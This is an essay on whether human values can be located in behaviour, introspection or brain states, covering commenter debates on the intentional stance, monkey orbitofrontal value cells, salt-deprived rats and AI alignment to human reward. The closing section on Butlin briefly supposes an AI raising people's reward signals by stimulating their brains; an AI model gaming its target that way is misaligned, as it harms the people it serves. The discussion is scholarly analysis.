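One reply is that people, unlike the robot, can think and talk about what they want. It came out of an exchange between Wei Dai and steven0461, two commenters on Alexander's essay. Another commenter had objected that the robot doesn't choose its actions for their consequences, whereas humans at least partly do. Wei Dai doubted that this difference helps much. He imagined a robot that behaves the same way but does choose by consequences. It represents the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and prefers there to be fewer blue cells. What does this robot want, given that the world isn't a grid of coloured cells? One commenter thought that altering its camera to see less blue would serve it just as well.

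steven0461 replied that the robot doesn't care what it actually wants. Humans do care, because they have additional structure that lets them consider the question. If someone asked him what he really wanted after a drastic change in his picture of the world, he would say that he had some guesses but would like to defer to a smarter version of himself. He also saw no reason to want something just because his habits made him look like a creature that wants it. Wei Dai summed this up by saying that people's actual values come from their being philosophers, not from their being consequentialists.

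If this is right, people, unlike the thermostat, have a standard of their own by which eating the Doritos can be a mistake. Other commenters had doubts, and one pointed out that people's philosophical intuitions vary much more than their basic desires do, so their values would vary widely too. Another imagined a robot that, when asked who should decide what it wants, gives a humble speech about a kinder and better-informed version of itself, then goes back to shooting blue things. We learn little about the robot's values from the speech because it doesn't affect what the robot does. Human reflection does affect what people do, though often weakly, and someone still has to decide how strong that effect must be before a person's answers count.

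A commenter on Steiner's essay quoted this exchange and argued that the thermostat analogy leaves out the part of a person that wants things. Steiner mostly agreed, but he thought introspection is better at producing speech than at ranking possible states of the universe. He added that there is no separate organ of introspection. Dividing a mind into a part that reflects and a part that acts is one more abstraction, and it can be done in more than one way. His reply gives us good reason to doubt that questioning people would yield a complete and exact set of values, but less reason to ignore an addict who says she doesn't want the heroin she keeps taking.

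Some of what people value may also be hard for them to state. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz (2024) argues against identifying values only with the brain's explicit representations of how good an action or outcome is. She suggests that some of what matters to an agent lies in how it divides up the possibilities. For example, Wei Dai's robot could not prefer fewer blue cells unless it already divided the world into coloured cells. A person listing her wants might take such a division for granted.

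### Predicting people who write about wanting

Another commenter argued that Steiner's view undermines itself. Anyone who builds an AI wants something from it, so a model of people that could predict its own invention must treat at least some people as agents. If we thought of humans as complicated thermostats following a flow chart, we would never predict that one of them would write an essay comparing humans to thermostats.

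Steiner's first counterexample was a simulation of a person in microscopic detail, which would reproduce the essay without ascribing wants to anyone. The commenter agreed that this would work with enough computing power, but said that no human could predict people that way, though an AI might. Steiner then suggested an alternative that needs less computation, a psychological model that divides the role of wants among several parts, which reinforce each other in some contexts and conflict in others. Such a model might reproduce everything people say about wanting even though none of its parts was a want. He didn't build one, so his suggestion shows only that the commenter's conclusion doesn't follow automatically.

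He had another reply. Even if any good model of Steiner must treat him as wanting something from his AI, there may be many such models, and they may attribute different wants to him. The objection would then show that human predictors have to attribute wants to people, but not that each person has exactly one correct set of wants.

The commenter asked what Steiner could mean by saying it would be bad to build an AI that assumes people are agents, if not that it would frustrate what people want. Steiner answered that he means bad by the standard of what he wants in the ordinary, contingent sense, which is how he is modelling himself at the moment. An AI could try to find and serve that self-model, but it wouldn't find a unique answer, because he uses several models of himself, all vague and fallible. The commenter came to accept that nobody could infer such wants directly from a person's physical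 state, at least without much more work in psychology and philosophy. That work might, for example, define a fair bargain between a person's conflicting wants.

The commenter also used the example of the chess champion Garry Kasparov. We can be confident that Kasparov will beat a randomly chosen player, although we can't predict his moves. To reach the same conclusion by simulating the separate parts of his mind, we would have to be about as good at chess as he is. The intentional stance lets us predict where he will end up with much less computation than he needs to get there. (Statistics about his past games would also do, as the commenter admitted, but they don't depend on any model of how he thinks.)

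This is a strong argument for the usefulness of wants, and it resembles Dennett's contest between the Earthling and the Martian. It doesn't conflict with Steiner's claim, because he agrees that models that include wants predict people well. Chess is also an unusually easy case, since the rules define winning. The prediction would be the same whether Kasparov wanted to win for its own sake or for the applause, and it might fail if someone offered him enough money to lose.

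Could it be enough that some models of a person are better than others? The commenter thought the brain must somehow weigh its models of itself against each other. If the weighing is simple, an algorithm could replace it. If it is necessary and messy, researchers should find out how it works and judge it morally. *The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology* gives a more general reason to take such models seriously. It argues that the logic of goals and beliefs follows from broad principles of scientific explanation. If so, the intentional stance is more than a human habit. But even if we are justified in ascribing goals in general, that doesn't tell us whether Steiner's goal was fruit or flavour.

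Steiner can agree that some models are better and ask what they are better for. In a comment on jbkjr's essay *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021), he wrote that the agent-like model an observer arrives at depends on the person being modeled, the observer, the environment and what the observer hopes to get from the model. He also borrowed Alexander's image of train lines that share a track for several stops and then diverge. A passenger doesn't need to choose between the lines until they diverge. Once they do, Steiner thinks it doesn't help to ask which one she really wanted from the start. She could board one and declare that it was the one she wanted, but that wouldn't have helped her choose.

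### Why the pattern should continue

The AI researcher Rohin Shah raised a different difficulty in the discussion of jbkjr's essay. He was questioning a common argument about the dangers of AI, not Steiner's account of human values. The argument is that an AI released into the world may do something new and catastrophic because it is an agent with the wrong goal. Suppose that calling it an agent means only that we can predict its behavior reliably by taking the intentional stance. None of the situations in which people have observed the system so far involved human extinction, so we need a reason to expect the stance to remain reliable when it leads us to predict extinction. Shah thought the stance explains the human concept of agency well but can't provide that reason by itself. We also need something else, such as details of how the system works inside or evidence about what its training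 tends to produce.

jbkjr replied that we can require a model to keep working in new situations before we accept it. To build such a model, we would want it to match the real causes of the system's behaviour as closely as possible, so we would need further assumptions about how the system thinks and learns. These assumptions would supplement the intentional stance without replacing it as an account of what "agent" means. Shah agreed. *agency is not a natural kind* expresses a related worry, that agency summarises many facts about how a system decides and acts, and that a summary which works well between humans may mislead us when we apply it to AI systems.

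The same difficulty affects Steiner's account of people. He can say that the fruit model fails when Doritos become available, but he couldn't have predicted that from the model alone. Someone who knew how his sense of taste responds to salt and fat could have predicted it. So there is a reason to look inside the head even if Steiner is right about values. The facts that explain why he chooses Doritos may also show how far each model of his wants can be trusted.

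## Value neurons in monkeys choosing juice

The strongest evidence that values are in the brain comes from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. In *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006) recorded single neurons there while monkeys chose between two juices. Some neurons' firing varied with how much the offered juice was worth to the monkey, which is what we would expect if values are brain states. But to find this relationship, the experimenters first had to infer the juice's worth from the monkeys' choices.

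### The exchange rate between two juices

On each trial the monkey looked at a point in the middle of a screen while two groups of coloured squares appeared, one on either side. The colour stood for the kind of juice and the number of squares for the amount. After a second or two the monkey moved its eyes to one of the groups and received that juice. The amounts and the sides varied unpredictably, so the monkey could not do well by always choosing the same side.

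In one session, the monkey chose a drop of the juice it liked better (A) over a drop of the other (B), but it chose B when offered enough of it. It chose each about equally often when offered about four drops of B against one of A. A curve fitted to all the choices in the session put this balance point at 4.1 drops of B.

Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, give a formula for this kind of calculation. Without a term for the order in which the offers appear, it is

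P(choose B) = Φ(a₀ + a₁ log(q<sub>B</sub>/q<sub>A</sub>)),

where q<sub>A</sub> and q<sub>B</sub> are the amounts on offer and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The monkey is indifferent when the expression in brackets is zero, so the exchange rate is exp(−a₀/a₁). The other quantity of interest is a₁, the steepness of the curve, which is higher when the monkey chooses more consistently. Suppose the best fit is a₀ = −5.64 and a₁ = 4. These two numbers are invented, but they give the exchange rate from the session above, since exp(5.64/4) is 4.1. The formula then predicts these choices:

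| Drops of B against one drop of A | Chance of choosing B |
|---|---|
| 1 | under 1% |
| 2 | under 1% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 4 | 46% |
| 6 | 94% |
| 10 | over 99% |

The choices show that one drop of A is worth as much as 4.1 drops of B. To conclude that A is always worth 4.1 times as much as B, we must also assume that value is linear, so that ten drops are worth ten times as much as one. *Choices, Values and Neurons*, a set of slides by Padoa-Schioppa (2010), states this assumption and notes that the rate varies with the monkey, the juices and the session.

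### Three kinds of cell

The exchange rate lets the experimenters put every offer on a single scale, measured in drops of B:

| Offer | Usual choice | Value of A offered | Value of B offered | Value chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2A or 1B | 2A | 8.2 | 1 | 8.2 |
| 1A or 1B | 1A | 4.1 | 1 | 4.1 |
| 1A or 3B | 1A | 4.1 | 3 | 4.1 |
| 1A or 6B | 6B | 4.1 | 6 | 6 |
| 1A or 10B | 10B | 4.1 | 10 | 10 |

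Padoa-Schioppa and Assad recorded 931 cells, divided each trial into seven time windows, and looked for quantities that would explain the firing. They found three groups of cells. *Offer value* cells followed the value of one of the juices on offer, shown in the third or fourth column, whichever juice the monkey chose. *Chosen value* cells followed the value of the chosen juice, shown in the last column. *Taste* cells responded to which juice the monkey had chosen, regardless of the amount.

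In one chosen value cell, a linear fit to chosen value explained 86 per cent of the variation in firing. A chosen value cell whose firing rises with value responds most to two drops of A, less to six drops of B, and least to one drop of A. A cell that tracked only the volume of juice would respond most to the six drops of B.

*Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) reports that the three quantities explained the recordings significantly better than many alternatives, including the total value on offer and the difference between the two values. The cells' activity did not depend on which side a juice appeared or on the direction of the eye movement, so they were not simply preparing the movement. Other laboratories found cells in the region whose activity combined the amount of juice with the delay before it arrived or the effort needed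 to get it. In one experiment, male macaques gave up some juice to look at pictures of females' hindquarters, and the cells' activity reflected that trade-off too.

The cells also have a property that economists would expect of values. *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant for changes of menu* (Padoa-Schioppa and Assad, 2007) reports a further experiment with three juices, in which a cell's response to one juice usually didn't depend on which other juice was available. If each drink keeps its value whatever the alternative, a monkey that always takes the drink with the higher value can't choose grape over apple, apple over water, and water over grape, because grape would have to be worth both more and less than water.

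But a given firing rate doesn't stand for a fixed value. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* describes how offer value cells adjust to the range of offers. Suppose a cell can add up to 20 spikes a second to its resting rate. Each drop of juice adds two spikes a second when the largest offer is ten drops, and four when it is five. The monkeys' preferences stay the same when the range changes, so something later in the decision circuit must correct for the adjustment. The firing rate alone therefore isn't enough to tell what the juice is worth. This isn't a serious problem for the brain-state answer, because the recent offers and the rest of the circuit are physical facts too.

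### Changing a choice with electric current

A cell can track value without affecting the choice. In *New insight into how brain neurons influence choices* (Bhandari, 2020), Padoa-Schioppa explains that value signals might instead guide learning, emotion, attention or movement. To test whether the cells affect choices, his laboratory passed small currents through electrodes in the orbitofrontal cortex of two monkeys while they were choosing.

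Cells for the two juices lie close together, so a current excites both. The experimenters worked around this problem by using the cells' adjustment to range. Suppose juice A's offers in a session vary in value over a range of 20 units and juice B's over a range of 10. If each group of cells has 20 spikes to cover its range, an extra spike represents one unit of A but only half a unit of B. A current that adds four spikes to each group should then raise the apparent value of A by four units and of B by two, and the monkey should choose A more often.

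The monkeys' choices shifted in this direction across 96 sessions with a current of 50 microamps. The correlation between the shift and the difference in ranges was about 0.34, so the ranges accounted for only about 12 per cent of the variation between sessions. For a stricter comparison, the experimenters ran 33 pairs of sessions back to back, keeping the electrode in place and the two juices the same, and changing only the amounts. The shift still tended to follow the ranges, which it would not have done if the electrode had simply been near more cells for one juice.

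In another experiment, the monkey saw the two offers one after the other. A strong current during one offer made the monkey more likely to choose the other. A current of 125 microamps during the second offer also made its choices more erratic. The current may have disturbed the comparison between the two values, but Ballesta and colleagues point out that a current that strong might have affected nearby fibres and, through them, other parts of the brain.

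They therefore repeated the experiment with 5 to 15 microamps, applying the current during the first offer in 49 sessions and during the second in 42. The exchange rate hardly changed in either case, but current during the second offer, when the monkey could first compare the two, made the choice curve less steep. In the invented example, if a₁ fell from 4 to 2 and the exchange rate stayed at 4.1, the monkey would choose six drops of B over one of A 78 per cent of the time instead of 94. The monkeys were no slower and made no more errors, so they had probably not just lost interest. Ballesta and colleagues conclude that the region helps compare values as well as represent them.

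### When the region is damaged or switched off

If values are in the orbitofrontal cortex, animals that lose it should choose badly. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai review experiments in which researchers let a monkey eat its fill of one food and then offered it a choice. Healthy monkeys tend to switch to something else, and monkeys with damage to the central part of the region do so much less. People with damage there are also more likely than others to make circular choices among foods, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. But Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that this damage leaves monkeys' basic food preferences intact, so those preferences must have some basis outside the damaged area.

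The evidence from rodents is mixed. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, switched off the medial part of the orbitofrontal cortex in rats and found no change in how they chose between foods. They had already found the same for the lateral part. The medial inactivation disrupted the same rats' behaviour in a different task, in which each reward took more effort than the last, so the inactivation did work.

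Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, got a very different result: when they switched off the lateral orbital area in mice choosing between juices, the exchange rate changed erratically and the choices became less consistent. They also found groups of cells like those in monkeys, except that the mouse cells responded to an offer's location. Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, found that rats needed both part of the orbitofrontal cortex and part of the striatum, a structure deeper in the brain, to make economic decisions.

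A prediction of reward can help an animal choose between options, or help it learn by giving it something to compare with the reward it gets. In *Value Representations in the Orbitofrontal Cortex Drive Learning, not Choice*, Miller, Botvinick and Brody argue from experiments with rats that the orbitofrontal signals are used for learning. If this were also true of monkeys, the cells would carry information about value, but the monkey wouldn't use it when choosing. The stimulation experiments are evidence against that, since the current changed the monkeys' choices within the same trial.

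### Choosing without computing a value

In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex (or anywhere else in the brain)*, Hayden and Niv (2021) doubt an assumption shared by most of these experiments, that the brain has cells specialized for encoding value. In an early version of their abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Does economic value reside in the brain?* (2020), they propose "that value is not represented in the brain".

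Hayden and Niv base part of their case on what economists mean by value. If an animal's choices are consistent enough, an economist can describe them with a set of numbers and say that the animal chooses as if it were maximising those numbers, even if no part of the animal calculates them. Hayden and Niv also draw on research into heuristics, the simple rules people use to decide without weighing everything up. For example, someone buying jam might take the brand she bought last time without asking what any of the jars is worth to her.

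Their alternative is that animals learn policies directly. A monkey might try both juices and, after each reward, become slightly more likely to make a similar choice next time. Over thousands of trials it would learn to take one drop of A over two of B, but six of B over one of A, without having to give either juice a value. An experimenter could still fit a curve to its choices and conclude that A was worth 4.1 times as much as B.

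In such a monkey, the value cells might respond to something that usually goes along with value, such as how closely the animal attends to an offer or how eagerly it will drink. A correlation alone can't exclude this, and neuroscientists who tried their usual methods on a computer chip found how easily correlations can mislead. Having so many correlations to choose from makes the problem worse. *Representations of Value in the Brain* describes neuroscientists' excitement when they first found correlates of value, but the question in its subtitle is whether there is now "an embarrassment of riches".

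Defenders of value cells can answer that some findings are hard for the alternatives to explain. Attention might account for a cell that fires more for larger amounts of juice, but it is less obvious why the cell's firing would then reflect the same trade-offs between amount, delay and effort as the monkey's choices. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, a 2025 review of theories about the orbitofrontal cortex, also describes cells that responded to an odour associated with a juice, but responded less to the same odour after the animal had drunk its fill of that juice. The stimulation results are even harder to explain without value cells, because the experimenters predicted the direction of the shift from how value cells adjust to range.

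These replies make it likely that something in the orbitofrontal cortex follows value closely and influences choice, but they don't show that the brain compares everything on a single scale. The 2025 review presents the value theory as one account of the region among others, and some neuroscientists think the region mainly keeps track of where the animal is in a task. In people, some scanning studies have found activity that follows the exchange rate between money and attractive faces, which suggests a common currency. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* reviews this evidence and questions whether it establishes a common currency. Hayden and Niv's proposal may therefore be right about some choices and wrong about others, such as those of a monkey that has had good reason to learn the relative worth of juices after months of choosing between them.

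### Can a brain scan correct a choice?

Economists have also argued about whether such findings can tell them what people prefer. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, say they cannot. On their view, economists use preferences in their models to describe choices, not the brain, so no discovery about the brain can refute those models. They argue that economists can test models that predict different choices by observing choices, and that differences between models that predict the same choices don't matter to economics. As Noahpinion's *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015) notes, Gul and Pesendorfer are happy for psychology to inspire new models but object to using it as evidence against existing ones.

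If a scanner showed a stronger value signal for apple juice while a woman repeatedly bought grape, Gul and Pesendorfer would say that she prefers grape, because they define preference by choice. In their view, the scientists would have learned something about her brain, but the scan would not be evidence against her preference for grape.

The main reply is that preferences are mental states and choices are evidence of them. For example, Hausman treats preferences as comparative evaluations, so someone can choose against her preference because of a false belief. The woman may have thought the grape carton contained apple juice. To infer her preference from her purchase, we need to know what she believed, and the purchase alone doesn't reveal that. *How mindless is standard economics really?* argues that ordinary economics already relies on evidence other than choices, because some of what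 its theories say could not show up in any choice.

Accepting this reply doesn't commit anyone to using brain scans. Econlib (2006) argues that evidence about the mind is always relevant to economics, while the relevance of evidence about the brain has to be judged case by case. It finds the slogan that economics should be "brainless, but not mindless", open to psychology but closed to neuroscience, slightly too strong. For example, economic theory leaves open whether people value money for itself or only for what it buys. Scans might help answer this by showing whether the brain responds to money as it does to things people consume straight away.

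In *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices*, Smith, Bernheim and colleagues (2014) scanned people who were looking at options without having to choose between them. They built statistical models relating this brain activity to choices the same people made at another time. They then used the models to predict choices between new items, and choices by people whose data they had not used to build the models. They concluded only that the predictions were accurate enough to show that the method was feasible. If it works, it would be useful where there are no choices to observe, as with a product that doesn't exist yet.

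The experiment gives some support to the mental view, because the scans carried information about preferences when nobody was choosing. But Gul and Pesendorfer could accept this result without changing their position, because the researchers were trying to predict what people would choose given the chance. When a scan and a choice disagreed, they counted the scan as wrong.

### A value or a good fit

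The monkey experiments depend on choices in the same way. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai write that "any operational measure of value requires a choice". The experimenters fit a curve to the monkey's choices, use it to calculate a value for each offer, and look for cells whose firing matches those values. By a "value cell", they mean a cell whose firing matches a quantity in their model. If they had assumed that the tenth drop of juice is worth less than the first, the calculated values would have been different, and the match might have been different too.

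This doesn't make the cells an artefact of the model. People first judged temperature by touch, and early thermometers had to agree roughly with those judgements to be trusted. Later, thermometers proved so reliable that people used them to correct the judgements. People might come to trust a measurement of value cells in the same way if it predicted an animal's behaviour in new situations better than the animal's past choices did. The stimulation experiments are a step in this direction, because the experimenters used facts about the cells to predict a change in the monkey's choices.

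Findings about juice choices are still far from explaining Ines's values. Padoa-Schioppa told Bhandari that the same circuit probably serves "even major life decisions", including whom to marry. Brain scans have found related activity when people make hypothetical moral choices about saving lives, so the idea isn't absurd. But Ines cares about her health even while she is asleep and not weighing any options. And like the brain scan at noon, a cell that fires when she considers the gym wouldn't establish what she wants from going.

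Even for juice, we can't answer every question about what the monkey wants by looking at the cells. Suppose a monkey usually chooses grape juice but chooses apple while the current is on. The experimenters say that the current raised the value of apple to the monkey. Someone else could say that the monkey still preferred grape and the current made it choose badly. Both interpretations fit the same recordings and choices. A defender of the brain-state answer might say that the circuit's normal activity fixes the preference, and that the current counts as interference because it comes from outside. But a bellyful of grape juice also comes from outside and changes how the cells fire, and most people would say that a monkey full of grape juice simply wants apple.

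## Salt-starved rats and the separate systems for reward and wanting

A monkey that drinks its fill of grape juice has a chance to learn that more of it no longer tastes as good, but rats can change what they want without such learning. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained rats to avoid a metal lever, changed their body chemistry overnight, and found that they rushed to the lever the next day. Anyone trying to identify the rats' values has to decide whether those values changed that night.

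### The lever and the salt water

Each of the twelve rats in the main experiment had a tube leading into its mouth. When one lever came out of the wall with a sound, the tube delivered a squirt of water about three times as salty as the sea. A second lever was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing. The liquid arrived whatever the rat did. After at least 50 pairings, the rats nibbled the sugar lever and retreated from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

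The experimenters then injected two drugs that mimic the effects of sodium deficiency and produce a strong appetite for salt by the next day. Laboratory rats get plenty of salt in their food, so this state was new to them. In the first half of the test, the levers appeared but no liquid followed, so the rats could not learn by tasting that they now liked salt. The first time the salt lever appeared, they approached, sniffed and nibbled it, and they pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their interest in the other two levers did not increase, so the drugs had not just made them more active.

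In the second half, salt water followed the lever again. The rats now stuck out their tongues and licked their paws, as rats do at sweet tastes, but tasting the salt didn't make the lever any more attractive than it already was. Five days later, with their sodium back to normal, they partly went back to avoiding the lever, even though they had mostly liked the strong salt when they last tasted it.

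In 21 other rats, the experimenters measured Fos, a protein that neurons make after being active. When salt-hungry rats saw the salt lever, Fos rose steeply in several regions linked to reward, including the area that contains many of the brain's dopamine neurons. Salt hunger alone had a smaller effect, in fewer regions. Fos also rose in the orbitofrontal cortex, where the monkeys' value cells are, but with so few rats this increase could have been due to chance (p = 0.11).

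### Why a stored value can't explain it

In simple models of learning, an animal stores a value for each cue and adjusts it after each experience:

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value),

where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Suppose that the salt counts as a reward of −1 and α is 0.1. After 50 pairings, the lever's stored value is about −0.99. Nothing has changed that number when the lever first appears after the injections, so the model predicts that the rat will retreat. A trial without salt would raise the value only to about −0.90. To push it above zero, the rat would have to taste the salt and enjoy it, but the rats approached before they had done so.

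Robinson and Berridge conclude that the rats had stored a link between the lever and a salty taste, and that their brains worked out afresh how attractive this taste was in the body's new state. They use a model from Zhang and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, which in simplified form is

attraction of the cue = r + log κ + γV.

Here r is the learned value, κ stands for the current state of the brain and body, and γV is the discounted value of what comes next. When the rat has enough sodium, κ is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the cue keeps its learned value. If r is −1, γV is zero and κ rises to 10, the attraction becomes −1 + 2.3, or 1.3. The model has to add the logarithm of κ, because multiplying a negative value by a positive number could never make it positive. But since the sugar lever became no more attractive, κ must rise for salt cues only,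 and the equation doesn't explain how the brain matches the need for sodium to the taste of salt.

In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, suggests that the rats could have learned while growing up that salt is good when they need it. They may have been slightly short of salt at times, and some of their food must have tasted a little salty. They could then have applied what they learned to the much stronger taste in the experiment. Byrnes thinks this is less likely than an innate response, but worth checking.

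### Wanting without liking

Kent Berridge distinguishes "liking" from "wanting", which people usually treat as the same thing. "Liking" is the pleasure reaction to a reward, which he measures in rats by their facial expressions and paw licks. "Wanting", or incentive salience, is the pull of a reward or its cue, and it shows in approach and effort. Berridge (2018) uses quotation marks to distinguish these basic brain processes from conscious feelings. Ines's flatmate meant more than incentive salience when he said that she wanted to go to the gym.

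Much of the evidence comes from studies of dopamine. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998), Berridge and Terry Robinson (not the Robinson of the salt experiment) reviewed earlier work and tested rats whose brains had lost nearly all their dopamine. The rats still reacted normally to sweet and bitter tastes. Berridge and Robinson concluded that dopamine causes neither the pleasure of a reward nor learning about it, but may make the reward "wanted". If they are right, Morillo was wrong to identify pleasure with dopamine release. Many neuroscientists, however, still regard dopamine as mainly a learning signal.

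The salt experiment doesn't separate "wanting" from "liking", because the two rose together. More than 80 per cent of the rats made "liking" expressions towards the salt lever before they had tasted any salt while starved of it. Drugs provide a better test, and Zhang and colleagues argue that amphetamine, or sensitisation by earlier doses of drugs, changes how strongly a cue for sugar attracts rats.

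On this theory of addiction, repeated drug use makes the system behind "wanting" oversensitive, so a cue such as a familiar street corner can set off a craving far stronger than the pleasure the drug gives. Berridge and Aldridge describe such cravings as a surge in decision utility, which is how strongly someone is moved to choose a thing, not how good it turns out to be. The rival view, which Robinson and Berridge quote from Roy Wise, is that cravings come from the rewarding effects of past food or drugs. The salt rats are a counterexample to this as a general rule, because all their earlier experiences of the strong salt were unpleasant. They tell us less about addicts, because they were not given an addictive drug.

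The distinction makes the brain-state answer harder to apply. Heroin may appear to have enormous value to an addict if an investigator measures "wanting," but little if he measures "liking." The addict may say that she values neither the craving nor the pleasure. The investigator has to choose which of these to count before using the measurements to determine the addict's values.

### A part that learns and a part that steers

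Byrnes explains the salt result with a broader theory of where motivation comes from. In *Two subsystems*, a chapter of his introduction to brain-like AI that he revised in January 2026, he divides the brain into two parts. The *Learning Subsystem* makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain, including the cortex, and acquires its contents during the animal's life. The *Steering Subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that evolution built. It produces innate reactions and sends reward signals to the Learning Subsystem. Byrnes suggests that squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to seek status partly because these signals reward different things in each species.

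The steering part has no direct access to learned concepts such as debt or soy sauce. Byrnes proposes that circuits he calls *Thought Assessors* connect it to them by learning to predict innate reactions from whatever the animal is thinking. When the salt lever appears, an assessor predicts salt, whatever the state of the rat's body. An innate circuit then makes this prediction off-putting if the rat has enough sodium and attractive if it doesn't, so the lever can become attractive overnight without the rat learning anything new.

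This may also explain why some wants fail to adjust. In experiments by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food. When the rats were thirsty instead of hungry, they pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, unless they had already drunk the sugar water while thirsty. Byrnes suggests that the predictions that reach the steering part fade quickly as the delay before a reward grows. In the salt experiment, the salt arrived as soon as its lever withdrew, but the rats in these experiments had to walk to a dispenser for the sugar water.

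Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he set out thirsty to find more watermelon, and felt nauseous only when he got close to the stalls. A list of his wants would have included watermelon when he set out, but probably not when he arrived. Byrnes added in January 2026 that he had oversimplified this example, because some bodily reactions in people also respond to more distant prospects.

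If Byrnes is right, people's values come from both parts. He distinguishes innate drives from explicit goals such as getting out of debt, which also depend on learned concepts. A complete map of Ines's hypothalamus might show why company and exercise feel good to her, but it wouldn't include her concept of the gym. The steering part is responsible for more than basic appetites, because on this theory even kindness to friends has innate roots.

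*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, supports a similar division with recent maps of cell types in the mouse brain. The hypothalamus, brainstem and nearby deep regions contain the greatest variety of neurons, while the cortex largely repeats the same types. Chen and Macosko compare the deep regions to a reward function with many separate components. In rodents, stimulating particular groups of these cells can produce thirst, itching or nausea. An essay in *Asterisk* magazine also cites work from Catherine Dulac's laboratory on circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and drive the animal to seek company.

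These findings fit the idea that many drives are innate, but a variety of cell types doesn't show that their combined output works as a reward function. Chen and Macosko also point out that drives change in strength at puberty and with body fat or social dominance, so the steering part is not a fixed list of things to value. The Thought Assessors are more speculative, and the Asterisk essay, which is sympathetic to Byrnes, says he has not fully worked out their biology.

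### A dislike that changed, or a constant concern?

An investigator with a record of everything in a rat's brain from the first training session to the last test could write that the rat disliked strong salt, came to like it, and later disliked it again. She could instead write that the rat wanted its sodium in balance all along, and that salt helped only when it was low on sodium.

The dopamine signals fit both descriptions. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that dopamine neurons fell below their normal activity when rats with enough sodium tasted salt. In sodium-depleted rats, the same taste produced peaks even higher than those for sugar. On the first description, the reward value of salt has changed. For the second, *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) provides a learning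 model with a drive that tracks how far the body is from balance. A simple version would be

reward = distance from balance before − distance from balance after.

If each squirt adds one unit of sodium, this gives:

| State of the rat | Distance before | Distance after | Reward | First description | Second description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough sodium | 0 | 1 | −1 | Dislikes salt | Wants balance |
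| Five units short | 5 | 4 | +1 | Likes salt | Wants balance |
| Enough sodium again | 0 | 1 | −1 | Dislikes salt | Wants balance |

The numbers are invented, but no recording of the reward signal could favour one description over the other, because both assign the same reward to the same taste in the same bodily state. They differ only in whether the bodily state counts as part of the rat's values or part of its circumstances.

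One way to decide whether the rats' values changed is to ask which description is shorter. A commenter raised the salt rats under *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, an essay by John Wentworth and David Lorell that treats reward signals as evidence of a person's values, and found it more insightful to say that the rats always value balance. The reply was that values have changed only if two sets of values summarise the rewards better than one. If a rat goes in and out of shortage every week, a single rule about balance is clearly shorter than a long list of changes, but if it is short of salt only once in its life, noting one change may be just as short. Whether the rat's values changed could then depend on how often researchers make it short of salt.

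Behaviour in other situations might help show what the rats were after. An animal that cares about bodily balance should press for sugar water when it is thirsty, but Dickinson and Balleine's rats didn't. This counts against a general concern for balance, unless the rats didn't know that sugar water would help. The salt rats may have been after something narrower than balance, such as a salty taste whenever they were short of sodium. The salt experiment doesn't distinguish these possibilities, just as a frog's tongue flicks don't show whether it is after flies or food.

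People don't follow one rule for such cases either. Nobody says that Ines's values change when she finishes lunch and stops wanting food. But most people would say that she came to care about new things at puberty, even though a single rule could cover both her childhood and adulthood. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes says that a brain of this kind can be described as a learning algorithm or as an agent with desires plus "a little demon" that alters them. The second description is closer to how people talk, and it makes the new desires seem to come from outside the agent.

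### Should an AI aim at human reward?

If rewards shape everything else people come to value, an AI might try to learn people's reward functions and give them lives that score highly. The philosopher Patrick Butlin assessed this proposal in *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (2021). He defines a person's reward function as her innate disposition to treat stimuli as having value for the purpose of learning what to value. A normal human reward function assigns positive value to food, sex and some kinds of company, and negative value to injury, but people have to learn to value ice cream, books and particular friends. In this sense, the reward function describes a person's most fundamental values.

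Butlin judges any such target by whether a life that scored highly on it would be good for the person living it. He checks whether that life would include things that philosophers often count as parts of a good life, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement. Reward does better on this test than one might expect. If people get high rewards from company only through real friendships, a high-reward life will include them. Some researchers also think that progress in learning is itself rewarding, in which case such a life would include gaining knowledge and developing abilities.

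He also gives three reasons for pessimism. One is that bodies generate their own reward signals, so it is unclear whether the signal belongs to the agent or to its environment. An AI that only had to raise the signal could do so by stimulating people's brains. Another is that nobody is sure how pleasure relates to reward. If they are the same, a life of pleasant simulated experiences would score highly, though many philosophers think it would not be a good one. Berridge's separation of "liking" from "wanting" gives a reason to doubt that they are the same, but doesn't settle which of them an AI should promote.

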